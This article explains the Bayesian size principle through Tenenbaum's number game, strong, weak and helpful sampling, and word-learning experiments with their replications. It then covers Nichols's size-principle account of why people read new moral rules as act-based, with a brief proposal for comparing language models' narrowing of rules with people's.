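# The Size Principle and How Broadly Language Models Generalize a New Norm from Examples

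## What is the size principle?

The size principle is a result in the Bayesian theory of learning from examples. When several rules fit everything a learner has seen, the principle favors the rule that covers the fewest cases, and each further example that fits that rule strengthens the preference. Cognitive scientists developed it in the late 1990s to explain how people learn concepts and word meanings from a few examples. Psychologists and philosophers later applied it to how people learn moral rules, and researchers have begun to test whether language models generalize from examples in the same way.

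Suppose a new lodger moves into a shared house, and a housemate mentions three things that broke a house rule last week, without stating the rule: a dirty pan in the sink, a dirty plate on the kitchen table and a dirty mug on the counter. The lodger can't tell by logic alone whether a coat over a kitchen chair or a wet towel on the bathroom floor would also break the rule, because the examples fit "no dirty dishes left out", "nothing left lying about in the kitchen" and "no mess anywhere in the house" equally well. Still, it is natural to lean towards the dishes rule, because it would be odd for all three examples to be dishes if the rule were about mess in general. The size principle expresses this intuition mathematically.

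### Hypotheses and likelihoods

A hypothesis, in this theory, is a candidate rule, and the theory treats it simply as the set of cases it covers. Its size, written |h|, is the number of cases in the set. The prior is how probable the hypothesis is before the learner has seen any example. The likelihood runs in the other direction: it is how probable those particular examples would be if the hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis once the examples are in:

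p(h | X) = p(X | h) · p(h) / Σ p(X | h′) · p(h′)

Here X stands for the examples. The sum underneath runs over every hypothesis the learner is entertaining, so the posteriors add up to 1.

May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols’s Rational Rules*, illustrates the likelihood with dice. A friend who owns dice with anywhere from 6 to 10 sides picks one at random and rolls it 12 times, getting a number below 6 every time. Any of the dice could produce these rolls, but a six-sided die produces any particular run of 12 such rolls with probability (1/6)¹², while the probability for a ten-sided die is (1/10)¹², about 460 times smaller. The ten-sided die spreads its probability over more outcomes, so each one is less likely. Similarly, a broad rule spreads its probability over more possible examples than a narrow one, so it gives a lower probability to the examples actually observed.

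### The number game

The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum built the theory around a guessing task called the number game. A computer program takes a whole number up to 100 and returns "yes" or "no" according to a simple hidden rule, such as "odd numbers" or "numbers between 30 and 45". The player sees a few numbers drawn at random from those that get a "yes", but none that get a "no", and then judges which other numbers would get a "yes".

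The numbers from 1 to 100 can form 2¹⁰⁰ different sets, and any of them could in principle be the rule. Yet Tenenbaum (1999), in *A Bayesian framework for concept learning*, observed that people can settle on one of a billion billion billion possible concepts, with reasonable confidence, after four examples.

In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum had eight people play the game by rating how probable it was that each of 30 test numbers belonged. After the single example 16, the ratings were vague. People rated 8 slightly higher than 9 and 17 slightly higher than 87, so both arithmetic and closeness seemed to count. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, the ratings were nearly 1 for powers of two and nearly 0 for other numbers, even though "even numbers" and "all numbers under 80" also fit the examples. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, which share no simple arithmetic property, people accepted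 numbers close to the examples, and their ratings fell below 50% about two or three numbers outside the examples' range.

Tenenbaum's explanation starts from an assumption about where the examples come from: each one is a random draw from the numbers that the true rule covers. If a hypothesis covers |h| numbers, it gives each of them a probability of 1/|h| on each draw. For n independent draws the probabilities multiply:

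p(X | h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ if every example is in h, and 0 otherwise

That formula is the size principle. A smaller |h| makes the likelihood larger, and the exponent n makes the gap between a small set and a large one grow exponentially with the number of examples. Tenenbaum, in *Bayesian modeling of human concept learning*, derived it for a task in which people guessed the healthy range of two blood measurements, and credited the computer scientist Stephen Muggleton with independently proposing similar principles for learning grammars. The random-draw assumption is called strong sampling. Under the alternative, weak sampling, someone picks the numbers without regard to the rule and then labels them, so the likelihood doesn't depend on the size of the set.

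### Powers of two against even numbers

A version with only two hypotheses illustrates the formula. In *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025) use the examples 2, 16 and 4 and ask whether the program would also produce 12. Up to 100, "powers of two" has 7 members (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64) and "even numbers" has 50. In this version, the learner initially considers the two hypotheses equally probable.

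The first example, 2, has probability 1/7 under powers of two and 1/50 under even numbers. The odds for the smaller set are therefore 50/7, or about 7 to 1. Each further example that fits both sets multiplies the odds by 50/7.

To turn these odds into a prediction, the learner averages over the hypotheses, weighting each by its posterior probability. A hypothesis either contains a number or does not, so the probability that a new number y belongs is the sum of the posteriors of the hypotheses that contain y. Only "even numbers" contains 12, so the probability that 12 belongs is the posterior of "even numbers".

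| Examples seen | Odds for powers of two | Probability of powers of two | Probability that 12 belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 7 to 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 2, 16 | 51 to 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 2, 16, 4 | 364 to 1 | 0.997 | 0.003 |

The number 8 is in both sets, so its probability stays at 1. The learner has become nearly certain that the program rejects 12, even though it has seen no rejected numbers and every example fits "even numbers".

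Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, give an example with a made-up word, "fep". A child who hears somebody call one Dalmatian a fep may reasonably guess that the word means "dog". If the next three feps are also Dalmatians, "Dalmatian" starts to look like the better guess. Older accounts of learning by elimination have trouble explaining this change, because the extra examples rule out no meaning that the first one allowed. The underlying intuition, which Xu and Tenenbaum call a suspicious coincidence, is that seeing only Dalmatians would be surprising if the word applied to all dogs and the examples were a random sample of feps.

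The learner narrows faster when the smallest hypothesis that fits is much smaller than the alternatives. After the examples 16, 8, 2 and 64, the likelihood favors powers of two over even numbers by about 2,600 to 1. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, the tightest range that fits is 16 to 23, which has 8 members, and a looser one, 15 to 24, has 10. Four examples favor the tighter range by only 2.4 to 1. Dozens of such ranges with different boundaries remain plausible, and averaging over them produces the gradual falling-off that people showed. The same formula therefore yields a sharp rule in the first case and something like a judgment of similarity in the second.

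Tenenbaum tested whether the model needed both the size-based likelihood and the averaging. The full model accounted for 91 percent of the variation in people's ratings. A version that averaged but ignored size accounted for 74 percent; it did well after one example but didn't narrow its generalizations as more were added. A version that adopted the smallest hypothesis that fit, without averaging, accounted for 47 percent, because it generalized much too narrowly when the examples were few or pointed to no clear rule. The exact percentages deserve little weight, since the study had only eight participants and the model had two adjustable parameters. The pattern of failures is more informative, because each reduced version failed where the theory predicts it would.

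### Why the smallest set does not simply win

The size principle favors smaller sets, but the two-hypothesis example leaves out the set {2, 4, 16}, which also fits the three examples and has only 3 members. Its likelihood is (1/3)³, or 1 in 27, against 1 in 343 for powers of two, so on likelihood alone it wins by about 13 to 1.

If this hypothesis has the same prior as the other two, its posterior is 0.93. The probability that 8 belongs then drops from 1 to about 0.07, even though 8 is a power of two like the three examples.

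Xu and Tenenbaum show that this problem is general. If a learner gives the same prior to every logically possible set, the best single hypothesis is always the set that contains only the examples, which "calls for no generalization at all". Averaging over all the hypotheses does not help either. Of the 2⁹⁷ sets that contain 2, 4 and 16, nearly all contain roughly half of the remaining numbers, so the average gives every unseen number, including 8, 12 and 87, the same probability of a little under one half. The learner cannot tell a natural continuation from an arbitrary one, however it turns its beliefs into predictions.

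A prior that puts most of its weight on relatively few hypotheses makes generalization possible. Tenenbaum's model of the number game gave nonzero prior probability to only 5,083 hypotheses, each a set of numbers. Some were arithmetic: odd and even numbers, squares, cubes, primes, multiples and powers of small numbers, and numbers with the same last digit. The others were unbroken ranges, such as 16 to 23. He gave each group half the prior probability, spread it evenly within the arithmetic group, and favored ranges of intermediate length.

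The prior also has to count against unnatural rules that fit the examples slightly better than the natural one. Murphy (2006), in *Bayesian concept learning*, a teaching chapter on Tenenbaum's thesis, gives the example "powers of two except 32". After 16, 8, 2 and 64, this rule has a higher likelihood than "powers of two" because it excludes 32, which has not turned up. The advantage is small, less than 2 to 1, and anybody who finds the rule unnatural will give it a prior low enough to outweigh that advantage many times over.

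The prior can offset the likelihood advantage of over-narrow hypotheses like these without permanently favoring over-broad ones. Suppose new powers of two keep appearing, with no repeats. After n examples, the hypothesis containing only those examples has n members, and its likelihood advantage over powers of two is (7/n)ⁿ. This peaks at about 13 to 1, when n is 3, and then shrinks until the two sets are the same at the seventh example. A learner who initially thought {2, 4, 16} a thousand times less probable than powers of two would still favor powers of two by almost 80 to 1 after those three examples. By contrast, the likelihood advantage of powers of two over even numbers is (50/7)ⁿ, which grows without limit. A fixed prior preference for even numbers can delay the narrowing, but enough examples will always overcome it.

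The theory therefore depends heavily on the prior, and the size principle doesn't explain where the prior comes from. In an example from Murphy, a person told that 1200, 1500, 900 and 1400 come from some arithmetic rule may think 400 likely to belong and 1183 unlikely. If told that the same numbers are healthy cholesterol levels, the person may well think the reverse, because different hypotheses are now worth considering. Murphy adds that a child and a mathematics professor will reach different answers from the same numbers, and that this is partly why people dispute Bayesian reasoning.

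### From numbers to norms

Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, extended the principle from word learning to moral rules. The examples become labelled violations, which are pieces of conduct that somebody has said break the rule. For their experiments in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) used the label "This is against the rule". They also stress that learners usually manage without negative evidence, meaning explicit statements of where a rule stops. The hypotheses become sets of forbidden conduct, which are often nested. For instance, a rule against breaking one's own promises forbids a subset of what a rule against all promise-breaking forbids.

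In the number game, narrowing from even numbers to powers of two only rules out numbers such as 12. Narrowing a prohibition can also affect what a person does, because they conclude that less is forbidden and may act on it. The lodger who settles on "no dirty dishes" will leave a coat on the kitchen chair, which breaks the rule if it actually covered the whole kitchen.

We can work through the lodger's reasoning in the same way with made-up numbers. Suppose there are 10 ways to leave dirty dishes out, 40 ways to leave anything lying about in the kitchen and 200 ways to make a mess in the house, with each set containing the one before. With equal priors, three dish examples favor the dish rule over the kitchen rule by 4³, or 64 to 1, and over the whole-house rule by 20³, or 8,000 to 1. The coat then has a probability of about 0.016 of breaking the rule, and the towel on the bathroom floor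 has a probability of about 0.0001.

These figures are less certain than the ones for numbers. There are exactly 50 even numbers up to 100, but the number of ways to leave things about in a kitchen depends on how finely one divides up conduct. If the lodger counts 20 ways instead of 40, the odds against the kitchen rule fall from 64 to 1 to 8 to 1, and the coat's probability rises to about 0.11. The prior matters just as much. A lodger who began by believing that house rules cover a whole room 64 times as often as they cover only the dishes would, after all three examples, give the coat a probability of 0.5.

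## When should a learner narrow, and do people do it?

The lodger's inference assumes that the housemate thought of three breaches of the rule more or less at random. If so, three dishes are good evidence that the rule is about dishes. Suppose instead that the lodger had pointed at the pan, the plate and the mug in turn and asked whether leaving each one there broke a rule. Three answers of "yes" would give the lodger the same three violations, but it would be no surprise that they were all dishes, because the lodger picked them.

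### Strong, weak and helpful sampling

Strong sampling, the random draw from the true rule's cases that the number game assumes, gives each example a likelihood of 1/|h|. Under weak sampling, the draw is instead from all N cases that could have come up, and somebody then says whether the rule covers the one drawn. The probability of drawing any particular case is 1/N, whatever the rule is. If the rule covers that case, the answer is certain to be "yes", and the likelihood of the case and the answer together is still 1/N. Every hypothesis that fits therefore has the same likelihood, which cancels out of Bayes' rule. For two hypotheses that both fit n examples, the odds are:

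strong sampling: p(h₁ | X) / p(h₂ | X) = (|h₂| / |h₁|)ⁿ · p(h₁) / p(h₂)

weak sampling: p(h₁ | X) / p(h₂ | X) = p(h₁) / p(h₂)

Under weak sampling, a positive example can rule out a hypothesis that excludes it, but it cannot favor the narrower of two hypotheses that both include it. In the shared-house example, with made-up numbers and equal priors, the probability that the coat on the kitchen chair broke the rule fell to about 0.016 after three dish examples. If the lodger picked the dishes, that probability stays at two thirds, because two of the three candidate rules cover the coat. To find out more, the lodger has to ask about the coat itself, and the answer may be "no".

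Whether strong sampling holds depends on how the examples reach the learner. If a housemate looks at objects around the house at random but mentions only those that break the rule, the objects mentioned are a random sample of violations, so strong sampling holds. A learner who hears only about violations therefore has some reason to assume strong sampling.

A person teaching a rule doesn't draw examples at random either. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) model a teacher who chooses examples that are likely to raise the learner's belief in the correct hypothesis. Such a teacher would avoid 16 as an example of an even number, since a learner might infer powers of two, and would pick something like 38. A learner who knows this can infer powers of two from 16 more confidently than if it had been drawn at random. In a simple version of the model, the probability that the teacher picks a number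 is proportional to the probability that a learner who assumed random draws would assign to the true rule after seeing it. If powers of two and even numbers are the only candidates and are equally probable at first, a single 16 then favors powers of two by about 51 to 1, compared with 7 to 1 for a random draw.

When a teacher chooses examples to help a learner, the learner can also infer something from what the teacher leaves out. In an experiment by Bonawitz and colleagues, preschool children discovered fewer of a toy's other functions after a knowledgeable teacher demonstrated one function than after a demonstration that looked accidental. The children seem to have assumed that a teacher would have shown them anything else worth finding. Similarly, a housemate who wanted to teach a rule about the whole kitchen would probably have mentioned the coat.

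### A mixture of strong and weak sampling

Real examples often fall somewhere between strong and weak sampling. *Sampling assumptions in inductive generalization* (Navarro, Dry and Lee, 2012) describes someone learning how strong beer is, whose first four beers are two Victoria Bitters, a Tooheys New and a Coopers Pale Ale, each with 4.5 or 4.6 percent alcohol. If these were four independent draws, they would be strong evidence that all beer is between 4 and 5 percent. But the second Victoria Bitter only repeats the first, and bars that serve one of these Australian brands often serve the others. A cautious drinker would learn less from them, and wouldn't be too surprised by a Belgian beer at 8.5 percent.

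To represent such caution, Navarro and colleagues suppose that each example has a probability t of being strongly sampled and is otherwise weakly sampled. The likelihood of one example is then:

p(x | h) = t/|h| + (1 − t)/N if x is in h, and 0 otherwise

The formula gives strong sampling when t is 1 and weak sampling when t is 0. The table applies it to the 7 powers of two and the 50 even numbers up to 100, again with equal priors.

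| Share strongly sampled (t) | Odds for powers of two, per example | Odds after 2, 16 and 4 | Probability that 12 belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 to 1 | 364 to 1 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 5.1 to 1 | 132 to 1 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 2.1 to 1 | 9.5 to 1 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 0.5 |

If a learner thinks that only one example in ten is informative (t = 0.1), each example still more than doubles the odds in favor of the narrow rule. This learner needs eight examples to get as far as a strong-sampling learner gets with three. At t = 0.0001, it would need about 4,800. The learner eventually reaches the narrow rule unless t is exactly zero, which is pure weak sampling.

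Navarro and colleagues also point out that a single set of judgments isn't enough to measure t. Someone who refuses to extend a rule very far after three examples may be assuming strong sampling, or may have expected narrow rules from the start. Only sampling assumptions make a person narrow further when new examples fall within the range of the old ones, so an experiment has to vary the number of examples and see whether the judgments change.

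### One Dalmatian against three

Xu and Tenenbaum tested this with words. They asked 22 adults to help a puppet who spoke another language find the objects he wanted. The adults saw either one or three photographs labeled with a made-up name, for example one Dalmatian or three Dalmatians called "feps". They then picked out the other feps from 24 photographs, which included two more Dalmatians, two dogs of other breeds and four other animals. Other trials did the same with green peppers and yellow trucks.

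After seeing one Dalmatian, or the equivalent pepper or truck, people chose the other dogs (or peppers or trucks) 76 percent of the time. After three Dalmatians, that fell to 16 percent, though they still chose the remaining Dalmatians 95 percent of the time. After a Dalmatian, a terrier and a mutt, they extended the word to the other dogs 91 percent of the time, so having three examples wasn't enough by itself to make them cautious.

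Three- and four-year-olds narrowed as well, from 31 percent to 13 percent, but the children who saw three objects also heard the word three times. So Xu and Tenenbaum tested another 36 children and named the single object three times. These children accepted the other dogs 40 percent of the time after one object and 6 percent after three, so the number of different examples mattered, and repetition of the word couldn't explain the result.

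A version of the Bayesian model without the size principle reproduced the judgments after one example but not the sharp narrowing after three. The full model's predictions correlated with the adults' average choices at 0.89, and at 0.99 once the researchers added a parameter that favored words for everyday kinds such as "dog". The model didn't need this parameter to fit the children's choices. The adults apparently began with a stronger expectation than the children that a new word would mean something like "dog", but three examples of Dalmatians were enough to overcome it.

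### The dispute over presentation

Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011) proposed that narrowing comes from comparing the examples rather than from reasoning about samples. People tend to compare objects that lie side by side, which draws attention to the details the objects share. People who see three Dalmatians together may therefore remember the spots better than people who see one. In the first experiment, adults saw the examples side by side and narrowed much as before. When a new group saw three examples one at a time, for a second each, the effect reversed, and people generalized more broadly from three examples than from one. Showing six examples in sequence did not restore the narrowing.

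These later experiments also changed the order of the trials, so that people saw the sets of three examples before the single ones. Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, separated the effects of the two changes in 12 experiments with 50 adults each. They measured the size of the effect with Cohen's d, the difference between two conditions in standard deviations; by convention, 0.5 is a medium effect. When the single examples came first, d was between 1.1 and 1.4, whether people saw the three examples together or in sequence. When the sets of three came first, d was between −0.43 and 0.02. Across all the experiments, order reliably predicted the size of the effect, but timing on its own did not.

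The earlier data fit this reading. The table gives the percentage of times adults extended the word to the broader everyday kind, such as other dogs. In two supplementary experiments, Spencer and colleagues showed the examples side by side but presented the sets of three first, and the difference had already shrunk to a few percentage points.

| Experiment | Presentation | Order | After one | After three |
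|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Tenenbaum | side by side | one first | 76 | 16 |
| Spencer and colleagues, first experiment | side by side | either first | 48 | 11 |
| Spencer and colleagues, supplementary | side by side | three first | 25 | 17 |
| Spencer and colleagues, supplementary | side by side | three first | 16 | 11 |
| Spencer and colleagues, second experiment | in sequence | three first | 31 | 53 |

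Lewis and Frank suggest that people who have just seen three green peppers treat a single green pepper as the fourth in a series, and so have already narrowed when they judge it. This is plausible but incomplete. If people were counting examples of one word, giving the single pepper a new name should have stopped them, but it made no difference. The suggestion also doesn't fully explain why the effect reversed when the examples came in sequence. Lewis and Frank offer only a guess about that, which they call "highly speculative". Still, they answered the main objection, because people do narrow when they see the examples one at a time. Order can't explain the results with children either, since Xu and Tenenbaum gave the single examples and the sets of three to different children.

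In two experiments, Jenkins (2015) found that children who knew more about categories generalized more broadly than both less knowledgeable children and adults. On the Bayesian account, the more knowledgeable children should instead narrow more when several examples all fit a small category. The model couldn't reproduce the observed pattern even with inputs that reflected the children's own judgments of similarity.

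### Smaller effects outside word learning

People narrow much less when the possible rules are ranges on a scale. Navarro and colleagues asked 22 students to judge, for instance, whether a bacterium could survive at various temperatures. Dots on a line marked temperatures it was known to survive, first three, then five, then ten. When the new dots left an end of the range unchanged, the students' estimates of the chance of survival beyond that end fell by an average of only 2.3 percentage points each time dots were added. In a second experiment with 20 people, the estimates fell by 3.0 points.

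Individual estimates of t varied widely around the averages. Some people showed almost pure weak sampling, some showed strong sampling, and many fell in between. Two students with estimates of 0.02 and 0.47 gave similar answers about the bacterium after three examples, because their priors happened to offset the difference in t, but their answers diverged as the examples accumulated. The researchers take 0.2 as a typical cautious value. In the number example, a t of 0.2 would favor powers of two by about 3 to 1 per example, compared with 7 to 1 under strong sampling.

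The effect can also disappear when people learn two categories together. In *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions*, Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues (2019) showed people rectangles that differed only in the position or height of a line inside them. People saw either 4 or 12 examples of a category, spread over the same range. When they saw only one category, those shown 12 examples were 12 to 13 percentage points less likely to extend it beyond that range. When they also saw four examples of a second category and had to sort each new item into one or the other, those shown 12 examples of the first category were about 7 points more likely to put an in-between item in it. People who gave probabilities instead of choosing showed no reliable change.

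Hendrickson and colleagues suggest that adding a second category changes how people assume the examples were sampled. When every example comes from one category, it is natural to assume that somebody drew from that category, but when there are two, people may assume that somebody drew from all the objects and then labelled them. That would be weak sampling, in which having more examples of one category only indicates that it is more common. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers acknowledge that the Bayesian model doesn't predict when people will switch assumptions.

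### Does it matter who chose the examples?

The theory's most distinctive prediction is that people should generalize differently from the same examples depending on how they believe the examples were chosen. An account based only on comparison and memory gives no reason to expect this.

The researchers who ran the Dalmatian experiments tested the prediction in a separate study with 14 adults and 24 children. Every learner ended up with three named objects from the same small category. In one group, a teacher who knew the word chose all three. In the other, learners saw one named object, chose two more themselves and heard that they had guessed correctly. People narrowed more when the teacher had chosen all three objects, with an effect size (d) of 1.49 for adults and 1.21 for children.

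In *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning* (2016), Lewis and Frank repeated this test five times with adults. All five experiments found effects in the same direction, with d between 0.17 and 0.71, but only two were statistically significant. Pooled with the original results, the effect was 0.53, about a third of the original estimate for adults. For the largest replication, they fixed the sample size in advance and recruited 500 people. It gave the clearest result, at 0.71, but they had to exclude about 30 percent of the participants, many of them for choosing different kinds of objects or answering inconsistently. The source of the examples seems to matter, but considerably less than the original study suggested.

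Even infants may consider how examples were chosen. Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2010) report in *Infants consider both the sample and the sampling process in inductive generalization* that infants adjusted their inferences when they saw explicit cues to strong or weak sampling.

Subtler cues often have little effect. In the second experiment by Navarro and colleagues, some people imagined that a local guide had handed them tasty fruit, and others that they had gathered the fruit more or less at random. The story made no detectable difference, but with 8 and 12 people in the two groups, the experiment could have detected only a large one. Hendrickson and colleagues did find an effect with 298 people in their two-category task. People who read that the examples were a random selection from a catalogue of objects put more in-between items in the category with 12 examples. A story about a helpful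 teacher removed that tendency but did not make people narrow. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people followed the size principle more often when strong sampling was explicit, but not consistently.

### When sets of the same size are not equally easy to learn

The size principle treats two hypotheses of the same size alike unless the prior separates them. In work on sound patterns, for example, infants who hear syllable triplets such as "leledi" could learn that the first two syllables match, that the last is "di", or both. With 20 syllables to choose from, 400 triplets fit each single pattern, so the size principle doesn't favor one over the other. Only 20 triplets fit both, so each example favors the combined pattern over either single one by 20 to 1. Infants behave somewhat as this predicts. They don't extend the matching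 pattern to triplets without "di" until they have heard a few examples that lack it.

In *Learning multiple rules simultaneously*, Gervain and Endress (2016) tested the account on adults, using longer strings. If people had settled on the combined pattern, they should have rejected any string that broke either half of it. The 40 adults in the first experiment recognized strings that followed both patterns and rejected strings that followed neither. When a string broke only one pattern, their answers did not differ reliably from chance. Across the experiments, people also found the "di" pattern easier to learn than the repetition, and patterns at the end of a string easier than patterns at the beginning, though set size explains neither difference.

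Gervain and Endress conclude that people learn whatever is most noticeable to them. A Bayesian could reply that noticeable patterns have higher priors, but then the explanation comes from the prior. The result is weaker evidence about narrowing, because the experiment didn't compare few examples with many.

### The human standard

These experiments are good evidence that people narrow as examples accumulate, but the amount varies too much to give a single figure. The difference was 60 percentage points for adults learning words, 12 or 13 points for a single category of rectangles, and 2 or 3 points per enlarged sample for ranges. Part of this variation follows from the size principle itself. "Dalmatian" is a much smaller category than "dog", with few natural categories in between, while a range of temperatures has many neighboring ranges of almost the same size. But the estimates of t already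 account for these differences in size and are still low for many people, so those people must also be discounting the examples.

A language model that narrows less than pure strong sampling predicts may therefore still behave like people. A fair comparison would give both the same task, with fresh trials for each number of examples, since earlier examples can affect later judgments. It would also vary what they are told about who chose the examples, because a fixed preference for narrow answers could otherwise be mistaken for sensitivity to sampling. For moral rules, the human standard has to come from separate experiments, because narrowing a prohibition permits more actions, while narrowing the meaning of a word like "fep" does not.

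## Why do people take a new rule to forbid acts and not outcomes?

The lodger who has settled on "no dirty dishes left out" still doesn't know exactly what the rule covers. Suppose a housemate leaves a dirty pan in the sink and the lodger walks past it. If the rule forbids only leaving dishes out, only the housemate has broken it. If it also forbids letting dirty dishes stay there, the lodger has broken it too, because the lodger could have washed the pan.

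People usually take a new rule to be act-based. In *Rational rules*, the philosopher Shaun Nichols (2021) calls a rule act-based if it forbids producing a consequence but doesn't forbid allowing it to occur or persist. An outcome-based rule forbids both. May gives the example of promises. People think they must keep their own promises, but they don't think the rule requires them to stop other people from breaking theirs.

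People also interpret new rules this way. *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post, describes a study in which Nichols and colleagues showed people examples of violations and then asked about other cases. When the examples described somebody doing something that caused an outcome, people extended the rule to other actions and other outcomes, but not to cases in which somebody failed to prevent the outcome. The researchers had to include such failures among the examples to teach people that the rule covered them. In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, Ayars and Nichols (2017) report that people inferred an act-based rule from a single violation in which somebody intentionally caused the outcome.

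### Emotion and moral grammar

There are two older alternatives to the size principle. One is that some ways of causing harm upset people more than others, and people's judgments follow their feelings. The other is moral nativism, which holds that humans are born with something like a grammar for moral rules, much as the linguist Noam Chomsky proposed for language.

Lopez (2018), in *Learning Moral Rules*, sets out the nativist argument before rejecting it. Most people think a bystander may divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most also think a bystander must not push a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, although this would also save five people and kill one. The doctrine of double effect accounts for both judgments. Under this doctrine, harming somebody as a means to a good end is worse than causing the same harm as a side effect.

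To judge in this way, a person must tell ends, means and side effects apart and recognize wrongs such as battery. The legal scholar John Mikhail argues that children are unlikely to pick up such abstract distinctions from instruction or learning, and that an innate moral faculty is therefore a more plausible source. This is an argument from the poverty of the stimulus, meaning that people know more than their evidence could have taught them.

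Both sides agree that the evidence children get is thin. Partington and colleagues point out that outside the law, hardly anybody states the full scope of a rule. They also cite an analysis of conversations between parents and children, which found that parents rarely give explicit moral instruction and that, when they do, it is usually a "no!" or a "don't!". The two sides disagree about how much a child can learn from such evidence. Lopez, a coauthor of the 2016 study with Nichols, thinks a child can learn a great deal from it, for the same reason that a child can learn what "fep" means from three Dalmatians.

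### The argument from nested rules

Nichols and colleagues start by comparing the cases that each candidate rule covers. An outcome-based rule about broken promises covers every case that the act-based rule covers, in which a person breaks a promise, plus those in which the person allows somebody else to break one. For any outcome, the act-based rule therefore covers fewer cases than the outcome-based rule.

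According to May, everyday experience and a collection of recorded conversations both suggest that adults often tell children only what the children themselves should or shouldn't do. Such instructions are consistent with both an act-based rule and an outcome-based one, since an adult who wanted as few broken promises in the world as possible would also tell a child not to break promises.

May's example of the die that rolls a number below 6 every time shows why the evidence is still informative. The six-sided die corresponds to the act-based rule, the ten-sided die to the outcome-based rule, and the numbers from 7 to 10 to cases of allowing. A ten-sided die could roll 12 low numbers in a row, but that would be odd. Likewise, if a rule covered allowing, it would be odd for adults to object only to things that people did.

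The child therefore infers the narrower rule, probably without realizing it. Nichols considers this inference rational because it follows the evidence, and a form of general-purpose learning because the same reasoning works for words and numbers. If he is right, we can explain why people read rules as act-based without appealing to an innate moral principle or an emotional reaction.

The distinction between doing and allowing doesn't separate the two trolley cases, because both bystanders do something that kills a person. Nichols explains double effect with a second pair of nested rules. In May's illustration, one child makes a classmate cry to create a diversion, and another sets off the fire alarm knowing that a classmate will cry. A rule that forbids only intentionally making someone cry is smaller than one that also forbids doing so as a foreseen side effect. If every known violation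 was intentional, the size principle again favors the smaller rule.

The nesting depends on the wording of the outcome-based rule. A rule against both breaking promises and allowing others to break them contains the act-based rule. But a utilitarian might prefer a rule of keeping the total number of broken promises as low as possible. This rule permits breaking one promise to prevent five other people from breaking theirs, which the act-based rule forbids. Neither rule contains the other, so the dice comparison doesn't fit exactly. The size principle can still favor the act-based rule without nesting, because the likelihood depends on how many cases each rule covers.

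### How much can one violation show?

Suppose the shared house also has a rule about the cat getting into the street. Say there are 5 ways to put the cat there, such as carrying it out or propping the front door open, and 5 ways to allow it to get there, such as not closing a window that somebody else opened. The act-based rule forbids only the first 5, while the outcome-based rule forbids all 10. Under strong sampling, any particular way of putting the cat in the street has a probability of 1/5 under the act-based rule and 1/10 under the outcome-based rule, so each such example doubles the odds in favor of the act-based rule.

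| Violations seen, all by doing | Odds for the act-based rule | Probability that allowing breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 0.11 |

After one violation, the size principle with these numbers still leaves a one-in-three chance that the lodger who ignores the open window is at fault. But the people in the experiment settled on the act-based reading after a single violation, so the size principle alone is too weak to explain their choice.

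People have far more chances to allow broken promises than to break promises themselves. If a learner counted 5 chances to break a promise and 45 to allow one to be broken, a single example of someone breaking a promise would favor the act-based rule by 10 to 1. But nobody knows how finely people divide up failures to act when they learn a rule, so a theorist could pick a count to fit almost any result.

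The participants may also have assumed that the experimenter chose the example to teach them the rule. Someone teaching an outcome-based rule should include a case of allowing the outcome, because only such a case shows that the rule covers more than acts. In a simple version of Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths's (2014) model of helpful teaching, a single example of someone breaking the rule by acting would favor the act-based rule by 4 to 1 in the cat example, twice the odds that a randomly drawn example would give.

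Finally, people may expect a rule to be act-based before they see any violation. To be 90 percent sure of this after one randomly drawn violation, a learner in the cat example would have to start out 82 percent sure. That initial expectation itself needs explaining, and Ayars and Nichols addressed this question.

### Learning what rules are usually like

Ayars and Nichols suggest that people learn this expectation from other rules. If most of the rules a child has learned are act-based, the child may come to expect the same of rules in general. They call this expectation an overhypothesis, a term from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. It acts as the prior for the next rule, so a single violation may be enough for the child to infer that the new rule is act-based too.

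In the first of three studies, people learned either three act-based rules or three outcome-based ones, and then a new rule. Those who had learned outcome-based rules were more likely to think the new rule forbade allowing the outcome. In the second study, people who had learned three outcome-based rules were more likely to read the new rule as outcome-based than people who had learned one.

A simple model, not taken from the paper, shows how this could work. The learner starts by treating every possible share of act-based rules, from none to all, as equally probable. After a act-based rules and c outcome-based ones, the probability that the next rule is act-based is:

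p(next rule is act-based) = (a + 1) / (a + c + 2)

One violation by doing then doubles the odds, as in the cat example.

| Earlier rules | Probability of an act-based rule before any violation | After one violation by doing |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| three act-based | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| one outcome-based | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| three outcome-based | 0.20 | 0.33 |

The model matches the direction of both results, but its learner starts the experiment having seen no rules, while the people in the studies had surely seen hundreds. That much experience should make an expectation hard to shift. If a learner had already seen 30 act-based rules, three outcome-based ones would lower its expectation only from 0.98 to 0.94, which an ordinary experiment would have trouble detecting. So the participants probably treated the experimenters' rules as a separate group, much as someone taking up a new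 sport expects its rules to resemble each other more than they resemble the law.

In the third study, people read examples of laws that were either act-based or accident-based and then learned a new rule. Accident-based laws impose strict liability, meaning a person can break them without intending to. People who had read accident-based laws were more likely to think the new rule also covered accidents.

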